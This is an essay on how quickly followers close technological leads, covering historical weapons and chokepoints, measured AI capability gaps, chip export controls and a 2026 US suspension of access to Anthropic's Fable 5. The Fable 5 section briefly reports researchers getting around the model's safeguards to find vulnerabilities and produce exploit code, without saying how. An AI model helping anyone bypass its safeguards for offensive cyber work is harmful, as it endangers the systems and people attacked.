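The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly in just over four years, much sooner than most American officials had expected. Other technological leads have lasted anywhere from less than a year to more than thirty years. How long a lead lasts depends mostly on how much of the leader's work a follower can skip. A follower can often skip the search for an idea that works, and sometimes the design as well, but it usually still has to build factories, train people and reorganise its armed forces.

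### Ways to catch up faster

When a leader succeeds, rivals learn that the thing can be done and can justify spending heavily on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

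Theft and published science help a follower avoid dead ends, as the spies at Los Alamos and the Smyth report did for the Soviet Union. A follower can also copy the product itself, sometimes after buying it from the leader. In 1944 three damaged American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart and by May 1947 were flying a copy, the Tu-4. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them for the MiG-15, the fighter that surprised Western pilots over Korea in 1950.

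Experts who leave can take with them skills that were never written down. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of its machines. By the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. AI researchers change companies frequently, though Ho points out that they move both to and from the leader. The leader can also read what the follower publishes, so open exchange shortens a lead only if the follower learns more from it than the leader does.

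### Why copying is hard

Much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they can do it but have never fully written it down. The United States had stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads, and struggled to produce it when it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The United States had this trouble with its own designs, so anyone who stole them may have even more.

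In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this problem has grown because weapons have become far more complex. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. They accept that imitation was fairly easy in the late nineteenth century, but they dispute the common view that latecomers, who avoid the cost of research and can now steal designs over the internet, have the advantage.

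Complex weapons are harder to copy because their parts interact. An engine that runs slightly hotter may need different materials around it, which change the aircraft's weight and therefore its flight controls. Engineers find most of these problems through testing, and the solutions are spread across many teams and suppliers. An imitator therefore needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test facilities, specialised suppliers and experienced workers. In 1900 a country with good civilian shipyards and steelworks already had much of what it needed to build a modern warship, but civilian industry provides less of what a stealth fighter requires.

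The Gillis support this by comparing Germany's quick response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's slow attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China reportedly stole a lot of data on American aircraft, yet its early J-20 fighters flew with Russian engines. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the Gillis' favour, because Germany in 1906 was one of the most advanced industrial countries and China in the 1990s was still poor. Some of the difference in how long they took must therefore come from the countries rather than the weapons. But China had money, samples and decades to work on jet engines, so its trouble with them is hard to explain without something like the Gillis' account.

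### Adoption-capacity theory

A state can have a weapon without being able to fight with it. This distinction is central to *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on two requirements.

The financial requirement is the cost of acquiring the innovation. It is high when each unit is expensive and the technology has only military uses, and lower when commercial industry already makes most of the parts. The organisational requirement is how much an armed force has to change its recruitment, training, doctrine and career paths. Horowitz expects organisations to change more easily if they are young, spend on experiments and define their main task broadly. For example, a navy that defines its task as winning battles between lines of battleships will find it hard to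 promote pilots.

If an innovation requires little money and little organisational change, it spreads quickly and the leader gains little. If money is the main obstacle, rich states adopt the innovation and the ranking of powers tends to stay the same. If the main obstacle is organisational change, newer and more flexible groups may benefit at the expense of established ones, which is how Horowitz explains the spread of suicide bombing among terrorist groups. Leads last longest when an innovation requires a lot of both, as aircraft carriers do, and very few countries have ever operated a large carrier fleet.

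The theory also explains why inventors sometimes lose their lead to others. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan used carriers more effectively in the Second World War. Horowitz therefore counts time from when someone demonstrates what an innovation can do, which may be long after its invention.

A weakness of the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to observe before an armed force tries to adopt an innovation. If the force fails, an analyst can always conclude that it lacked the capacity. Horowitz's three indicators reduce this problem, but they are rough. An organisation's age, for example, is a poor guide to the capacity of a military that has just lost a war and dismissed its senior officers.

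### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns and could reach 21 knots, while most earlier battleships had four and a top speed of about 18 knots. It made every existing battleship second-rate, and Britain owned more of them than anyone else. Critics complained that the Royal Navy had thrown away its superiority and let Germany compete from a fresh start.

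The Royal Navy defended building HMS Dreadnought by arguing that another country would soon build an all-big-gun battleship anyway. The US Congress had authorised two in 1905, and Japan had already begun one, though it finished the ship with a mixture of guns. If existing battleships were going to become obsolete, Britain preferred to have a lead of a few years in building their replacements.

Germany took less than three years to put *Nassau*, its first equivalent of HMS *Dreadnought*, into service. It already had the shipyards, the gunmaker Krupp and a navy that trained to fight in battleships, so its main problem was money. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, because the new ships did not fit. *Nassau* still had smaller guns and an older type of engine than *Dreadnought*.

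Britain had at least four dreadnoughts by the time Germany had one, and about 20 to Germany's 13 when war began in 1914. Its lead in time was short, but its larger shipbuilding industry kept it ahead in numbers for as long as it was willing to pay. Because dreadnoughts made its older ships much less valuable, Britain had to pay to build a superior fleet again.

### Thermonuclear weapons

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States exploded the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. The length of its lead over the Soviet Union depends on what counts as catching up.

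The United States tested a two-stage thermonuclear device in November 1952. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that contained fusion fuel but got most of its energy from fission and, unlike the American design, could not be scaled up to the megaton range. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage weapon on 22 November 1955, three years after the American test. However, the American device of 1952 weighed more than 60 tons and needed refrigeration equipment, so it could not have been used in a war. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 device from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with a two-stage weapon until May 1956.

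Espionage helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than it had with the fission bomb. Klaus Fuchs was already in prison when American scientists found the design that worked in early 1951, and the information he had passed on earlier concerned an approach that failed. The Soviet Union caught up quickly because its fission project had already given it laboratories, reactors and an experienced workforce. The same bomber crews also carried the new bombs, so the armed forces had little to reorganise.

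How quickly a country catches up depends heavily on how much effort it makes. China tested a thermonuclear weapon 32 months after its first fission bomb, while France, which was much richer, took eight and a half years.

### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft use their shape and special coatings to reflect very little radar energy back to the receiver. The American F-117 became the first operational stealth aircraft in October 1983, and the US government kept its existence secret until 1988. In September 2017, almost 34 years after the F-117 became operational, China confirmed that its J-20 was in service. Russia received its first production Su-57 in 2020.

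That figure overstates how far behind China was in 2017. The F-117 was a slow attack aircraft with no radar, while the J-20 is a fast fighter. Its closer equivalent is the F-22, which entered service in December 2005, less than 12 years before the J-20. However, a single J-20 unit did not match the American fleet, and the Gillis doubt that the aircraft is as good as the F-22.

| Technology | Leader's first success | Follower's first success | Interval | Sources for the dates |
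|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Roberts; Gröner |
| Test of a weapon with substantial fusion fuel | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months | Holloway |
| Test of a two-stage thermonuclear device | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 3 years | Holloway |
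| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, October 1983 | China, by September 2017 | about 34 years | US Air Force; Chinese defence ministry |
| Stealth air-superiority fighter in service | United States, December 2005 | China, by September 2017 | under 12 years | US Air Force; Chinese defence ministry |

The battleship dates come from John Roberts's *The Battleship Dreadnought* (1992) and Erich Gröner's *German Warships 1815–1945* (1990). The thermonuclear dates come from David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The stealth dates come from the US Air Force's published histories of its aircraft and a Chinese defence ministry briefing of September 2017.

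Even a lead of decades did not make stealth aircraft invulnerable. In 1999 Serbian forces, who had no prospect of building a stealth aircraft, shot down an F-117 with a missile system that dated from the early 1960s. In most of these cases, a rival with no hope of winning a race to build the same technology can still try to avoid defeat by looking for a counter that is easier to build than a copy.

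### Measured gaps in AI

Most leads that researchers have measured in AI are under a year, close to the shortest interval in the table. The best models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how soon a capability becomes available to everyone.

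Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

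The four-month figure depends on a lenient test and is at the low end of what Epoch's data support. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 percent of the simulated scores that Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. If its central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also compares the average score gap, 8 points, to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

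In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in their ability to attack computer systems, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that simulation as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

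AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Later evidence suggests this warning was sensible. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, although it did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cyber index. Because AISI and Epoch use different tests, this figure does not prove that the gap widened after July.

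The most quoted figure for the gap between countries comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It uses Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 39 points, or 2.7 percent. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" and that models from the two countries have traded places at the top several times since early 2025.

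On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and American companies crack down on copying.

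### Scores, months and deployed strength

Stanford HAI and Epoch can both be right about their data because they measure different things. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a model that leads by *d* points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 56 percent for a 39-point lead. Expressing the gap as "2.7 percent" is not meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every score would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing any prediction.

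A model that wins only 56 percent of votes can also be much more capable than its rival. According to Ho, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, at about the same rate, although GPT-5 mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Many Arena users ask questions that both models can answer well, and then choose on style.

The gap between models on benchmarks also depends on the choice of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Mythos Preview 95.0 on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, which were too easy to separate the two models. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 91.4 and 92.9 respectively. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1.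 CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 overall matched a closed model released six months earlier.

Private tests matter because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models trail closed ones by almost twice as much on private benchmarks as on public ones. Lags measured from public release can also be too short, because developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The figure is the author's personal estimate, but some upward adjustment is probably right.

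If the frontier advances by *g* points a month and the follower is *L* months behind, the gap in score is roughly *gL*. A constant lag of seven months therefore means a larger gap in score whenever progress speeds up, and it may matter far more if AI begins to automate research. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, but a government planning its defences needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two times are equal only if the lag stays constant.

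Neither number measures deployed strength, meaning what a country's companies and armed forces can do with AI. That depends on how many copies of a model they have the computing power to run, and on whether their organisations can make use of it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. With equally good and equally efficient models, the Americans could run about 16 times as many copies. Horowitz's organisational requirement applies to both sides, and a country with somewhat worse models could still get more military value out of them if its officers were more willing to change how they work. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that American debates mix all of these together, so that almost any Chinese advantage is treated as evidence that China is catching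 up.

### Stolen weights and copied outputs

If a follower stole the weights of the leader's newest model, the gap in score and the lag would both disappear at once. If the leader had not yet released the model, outsiders who relied on published benchmarks might not know how large the jump had been. The theft would do much less for deployed strength, because a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could still run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

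The lag would also start to grow again as soon as the leader finished its next model. The follower would then have to steal again or learn to train such models itself, because weights contain the result of training but not the data, software or experience that produced it. It would have an excellent starting point, though, since it could modify the stolen model and study its behaviour without restriction. The Gillis' argument applies only in part here, because stolen weights work immediately on any suitable chips, while a stolen fighter design is useless until someone can make the engine.

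Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, is slower but doesn't require breaking into the rival's systems. CNAS (2026) describes it as prompting one model and using the responses to train another. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by doing this on a large scale and by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so its account of their success needs some independent support.

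According to Ho's essay, researchers can transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model through distillation, which means training that model on R1's output. This takes about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the distilled models perform worse than the original. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled model with slightly fewer active parameters (the numbers that a model uses for each word) scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Ho guesses that distillation can offset a several-fold disadvantage in computing power but probably not a tenfold one.

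IFP estimates, again according to ChinaTalk, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. This leaves close to the seven months that Epoch measured. The estimate rests on thin evidence and omits other advantages of following, such as buying training data for less a few months later.

Distillation probably narrows the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in ability, since a follower can collect outputs on the skills that benchmarks test. It shortens the follower's lag but cannot by itself put the follower ahead, because the follower is learning from a model that already exists and then needs time for its own training run. It adds to deployed strength mainly by making good models cheaper to run. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the gain also depends on how many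 outputs the follower can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. The leader can limit the supply of outputs by hiding its models' reasoning or by keeping its best models to itself, though withholding a model also means giving up the revenue from selling it.

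## Monopolies over materials, machines and networks

A leader can also hold rivals back through a chokepoint, which is an input, machine or network that others need and one actor controls. That actor may have no better weapons than anyone else. Its power depends on how badly others need what it controls and how long they would take to find a substitute.

The owner of a chokepoint can deny others access, as a state does when it stops an export. If the chokepoint is a network, the owner can also watch what passes through it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. An owner often has to choose between them, because a rival cut off from a network no longer sends information through it. Denial is also obvious at once, while interception can go on for years before its targets find out and look for another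 route.

### Bengal saltpetre

Gunpowder is about three-quarters saltpetre, or potassium nitrate. In northern Europe, collectors extracted it from the soil of stables and cellars, which was slow and made them unpopular with householders. In Bihar, then under the ruler of Bengal, it formed on the ground in the dry season, and labour was cheap. The Dutch, French and English trading companies bought it there.

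In 1758, a year after its victory at Plassey, the English East India Company obtained a monopoly on Bihar's saltpetre from the ruler it had just installed. This probably gave Britain control of most of the saltpetre traded between continents. A common estimate is that Britain had 70 percent of world production, but nobody kept count at the time.

The Company then decided how much saltpeter its European competitors could have. It sold the Dutch limited quantities, while France, at war with Britain until 1763, got almost none. James Frey argues in *The Indian Saltpeter Trade* (2009) that this supply helped make Britain a global power. French forces ran short of powder during the war, but this was partly because the private company that held the French powder contract had little reason to produce more than it required.

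In 1775 the French finance minister, Turgot, replaced that company with a state agency and made the chemist Antoine Lavoisier one of its directors. The agency improved refining and encouraged people to build beds in which rotting waste produced saltpetre. Within a few years France had a surplus of powder, and much of it went to Britain's rebellious colonies. Orlando Stephenson's *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776* (1925) finds that well over 90 percent of the Americans' powder in the first two and a half years of their war came from abroad, either as powder or as saltpetre.

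France therefore took about 20 years to escape the monopoly, but it did very little about the problem for most of that time. Other countries went on buying from India. In late 1861 Britain stopped a large shipment of saltpetre to the United States, whose navy had seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. The United States soon released the envoys. Britain was also sending troops to Canada, so the saltpetre was only part of the pressure, but controlling the supply still gave Britain leverage a century after Plassey.

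### Textile machinery

In the 1780s nearly all the world's water-powered cotton spinning was in Britain, and Parliament tried to keep it there. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and acts of 1774 and 1781 banned exporting tools, machines and plans for making cotton cloth. By then a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker.

These bans did not keep the knowledge in Britain. Samuel Slater had taken it to Rhode Island by 1790. In 1798 Lieven Bauwens smuggled parts of British spinning machines to the Continent, and a year later the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill began building machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. His family's firm later sold machinery across Europe. David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), a history of the bans, describes how hard they were to enforce.

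The United States took much longer to build a cotton industry than to build a mill. Albert Gallatin, the US Treasury Secretary, counted about 8,000 cotton spindles in American mills at the end of 1807, 17 years after Slater's first mill. He expected 80,000 by 1811. The main change was the US embargo on its own foreign trade, which kept out British cloth. Americans paid for the new industry through higher cloth prices, caused first by the embargo, then by the War of 1812, and later by a protective tariff.

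Cheap British cloth probably held American mills back more than Britain's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery did. Britain still had more than half the world's cotton spindles in the 1830s. It lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery ban in 1843, after British machine-makers had complained for years that the machinery ban drove their foreign customers to competitors.

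### Submarine cables

British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables in 1892 and 56 percent in 1908, according to Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991). They also manufactured most new cable, and British colonies supplied much of the gutta-percha, a tree gum used to insulate it. Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa during the Boer War (1899–1902), which showed other governments how exposed their own communications were.

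Germany therefore started looking for alternatives well before the First World War. It opened its own cable to New York in 1900, and in 1903 the government pressed two competing radio businesses to merge as Telefunken. By 1914 Telefunken's station at Nauen, near Berlin, could reach the United States and the German colony of Togo. Germany's cables were of little use once war came, because a British ship cut them in the English Channel on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war.

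Cutting the cables let Britain intercept more German messages. Germany now had to send messages by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over the cables of neutral countries, many of which passed through Britain. Within months, British naval codebreakers had copies of the main German naval codebooks. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. His telegram travelled over an American diplomatic line that ran through London, where the codebreakers read it.

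The British obtained a second copy in Mexico so they could show the telegram to the Americans without revealing that they were reading American traffic. The United States entered the war in April, partly because of the telegram and partly because of German submarine attacks. Wireless had let Germany keep communicating with the rest of the world, but it had also made its messages easier to intercept. Germany also lost its radio stations in Africa within the first year of the war.

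### How advanced chips became a chokepoint

The main chokepoint in AI is the manufacture of advanced chips. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss, in Germany, and their light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

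TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, by the usual estimate. These include the AI chips that Nvidia designs but does not manufacture. A country that wants to make such chips on its own would need to replace both companies and many of their suppliers. This is the same problem of absorptive capacity that the Gillis describe for fighter aircraft, and in the chip industry even the leaders depend on one another.

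Since no single country owns the whole chain, the United States needs the cooperation or compliance of others. Some of its rules apply to foreign products made with American technology, which gives it legal power over factories abroad. It also pressures allied governments. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019.

### American export controls at the end of 2026

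The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised those controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and several further rules have closed ways around them. One of these came to light in 2024, when TSMC was found to have made large numbers of AI chip components that reached the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories should check their customers.

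In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed controls on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, and of weaker chips. The government now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. According to the text in the Federal Register, exporters must certify that the sale will not cause a shortage for American customers and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of the volume sold in the United States.

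The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries and to China-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, including Southeast Asia.

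The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of what developers use to train a frontier model. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting a few hundred chips in each.

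Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. Denial on this scale therefore requires considerable monitoring, much of it by private companies.

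Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries that newly need licences, with an exception for American companies there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The BIS rule also formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced, and its export category for AI model weights.

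### How far the controls have slowed China

American export controls seem to have limited China's supply of chips much more than the quality of its models. By IFP and Epoch AI estimates, Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the computing power of American developers, but their models are only seven months behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, but he said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

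Production figures support him. A senior American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made fairly advanced processors with older ASML machines since at least 2023, but it has to print each layer in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies also spend far more on data centres and would be ahead in any case. Smuggling weakened the controls, too. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Rented chips and distillation also helped Chinese developers. The effect of the rules since 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what a strictly enforced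 ban would do, and the rule on rented chips is too recent to judge.

China has put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of its national chip fund. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, in a programme that people involved compared to the Manhattan Project. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Chinese regulators have also told companies not to buy some of the Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, which suggests they care more about building up Chinese chipmakers than about having more computing power this year.

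### China's rare-earth controls

China controls a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into strong permanent magnets for motors, missiles and factory machinery. Like uranium, they are fairly common in the ground, but separating them is difficult and dirty. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China accounted for about 60 percent of mining, 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of permanent magnet production.

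In April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. In October China announced much broader rules, partly modelled on American export rules. They would have covered some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and exporters would have needed case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chips.

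Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China used its chokepoint to win relief from American export controls, although the controls on advanced chips stayed in place.

Other countries had been warned in 2010, when China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then funded the expansion of Lynas, an Australian producer, built up stocks and redesigned some products to use less rare-earth material. Ten years later, Japan still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. The United States did much less until 2025, when the Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in the mining company MP Materials and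 guaranteed it a minimum price of nearly twice the market level. The company's large new magnet factory is due to open in 2028.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to a finished AI model, and US allies lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had also given a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States.

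Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

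The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the government gave no details of its concern in the order.

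Most users could fall back on an older model, since Anthropic's others stayed available, and the error message that Willison received recommended one of them. People who needed the newest abilities had the most to lose, and CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to protect. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

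Allied leaders reacted mainly to the precedent the ban set. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the ban showed the danger of relying on a few models. Bergen and Nussbaum reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that within four days the French government announced its civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company. The announcement also said French intelligence was replacing the American software company Palantir, which replied that its contract remained in force and ran for several more years.

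Such announcements are weak evidence that Europe will become independent. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* put Mistral's expected valuation at about a fortieth of Anthropic's. DW quotes the president of Germany's ifo Institute as saying that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

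Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back for users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

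By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The dispute therefore gave the government a closer view of the company's work. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

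A model that runs only on its developer's computers gives the developer both powers of a chokepoint, which are cutting customers off and monitoring them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, and it already kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A developer has neither power over an open-weight model that customers run themselves, which gives Chinese developers a selling point in allied countries. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) also points to a financial cost at home, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models.

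### What escape cost

The cases partly support the common claim that using a chokepoint leads others to find ways around it, but this was usually slow and often incomplete.

| Chokepoint | Substitute | Time taken | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal saltpetre | French state production | About 20 years after 1758, but only a few after reform began | More labour than in India |
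| British textile machinery | American mills | About a year for one mill, 20 for a sizeable industry | Dearer cloth and a tariff |
| British cables | German wireless | About 10 years | Overseas stations lost; messages easy to intercept |
| EUV machines | Chinese EUV machine | 9 to 11 years after 2019, if forecasts hold | Tens of billions of dollars for the wider chip industry |
| Chinese rare earths | Other suppliers for Japan | More than 10 years | Still about 60 percent dependent |
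| Claude Fable 5 | Older or rival models | Hours | Less capable; no allied equivalent |

The search for alternatives sometimes began for reasons other than an actual denial of access. Slater and Cockerill went abroad to make money and would have done so without the bans. Germany began building its wireless network more than a decade before Britain cut its cables, because it could see that Britain might. An owner that doesn't deny others access therefore still loses its chokepoint eventually, though it may well keep it longer.

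A warning does not guarantee a response either. France waited until 1775, and the United States took 15 years to act on what had happened to Japan. Substitutes cost more than the original while the original is on sale, so governments and companies tend to lose interest once supplies resume. Allied governments may lose interest now that Fable 5 is back. China is less likely to, because the restrictions on its chip industry have lasted for years and mostly tightened.

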